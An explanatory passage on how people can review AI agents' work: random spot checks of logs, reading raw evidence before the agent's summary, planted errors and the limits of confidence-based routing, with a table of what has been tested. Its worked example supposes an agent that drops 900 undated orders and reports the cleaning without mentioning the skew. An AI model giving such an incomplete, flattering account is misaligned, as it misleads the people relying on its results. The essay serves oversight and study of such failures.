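Five real language models nearly always picked the report with the highest expected reward when the researchers listed the reward for each option. They did so much less often when they had to work out the incentive from a description of the rule. The mathematical proof for the mixed rule shows only that honesty beats hiding everything, not that it beats every partial distortion, though the simulation covered some of those.

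No people took part, and a list of ratings is much simpler than an agent's summary. Still, checking only what the summary mentions can miss a bad decision even when the agent is honest, because the agent may leave out a decision it didn't recognise as important.

Using the AI's confidence to decide which answers people check has a similar weakness. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the human majority was right and the AI was wrong on 85 of the 952 questions, but a system that sent low-confidence questions to people sent only nine of those 85. On the transcripts involving deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

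Random checks are a poor way to catch any one error. *EviSearch* (2026), a paper on extracting results from clinical trials, points out that checking a random fraction of items finds the same fraction of the errors on average. Random checks are mainly useful for estimating how often errors occur in items nobody would otherwise check.

### A worked review of one task

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to calculate last year's average delivery time in each region. The agent removes 900 of the 12,000 orders because they have no delivery date. Many of these were lost parcels, so removing them makes the service look more reliable than it was. In its summary, the agent truthfully reports that it cleaned the data, calculated the averages and passed all the tests.

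The review could go as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the developer writes down what a correct result requires. The list includes a question about conduct: did the agent change which orders count?
2. When the agent finishes, a program picks 10 of the 200 actions in its log at random, before anyone reads the summary.
3. The developer looks at the raw evidence, starting with the changed code and the number of orders before and after each step, then records a provisional verdict. The count falls from 12,000 to 11,100.
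4. A display lists the choices that the instructions left open, with a link from each to the log. It marks a requirement as met only if something other than the agent's own statement confirms it. Otherwise the display says that the only evidence is the agent's word.
5. The developer inspects the ten random actions, along with any that look risky, such as deletions.
6. The developer reads the summary last, compares it with the log and gives a reason for any change of verdict.

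If three of the 200 actions would reveal the missing orders, the chance that ten random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (190 × 189 × 188) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 14%

That is low for a single review. But if the agent does the same thing in 20 similar tasks, the chance of finding it at least once is about 95%, provided the developer recognises the problem when they see it.

The order of the steps matters because people tend to agree with labels they have already seen. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer checked a program's labels for agents' behaviour while seeing them, and for 67 of 90 runs confirmed all the labels in a single step. The researchers also had two people label 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any labels, which is a much better test of whether the labels are right.

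As a further safeguard, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that known errors occasionally be planted in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses several may need a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could misuse records of these results to judge staff.

The evidence for these steps varies a good deal:

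| Step | What researchers have tested | What they have not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional verdict first | Short judgments with AI advice, with mixed results | Reviews of long agent logs |
| Raw evidence before the summary | Search results and quotations for checking single sentences, which helped at first but not in a later round | The same approach to hours of an agent's work |
| Requirements and marked assumptions | A display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried with 12 people, who caught no more errors with it | Marked assumptions alone, or ticks that need independent confirmation |
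| Random checks | A proof, a simulation and five language models, by Zhang and colleagues | Human reviewers and agents' written summaries |
| Planted errors | Nothing in the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which only proposes them | Whether they keep reviewers of agents alert |

No one has tested the steps together either, and they may compete for the reviewer's time. A developer who spends ten minutes checking random actions has ten fewer minutes to check the order counts, which in this case would have exposed the problem immediately.
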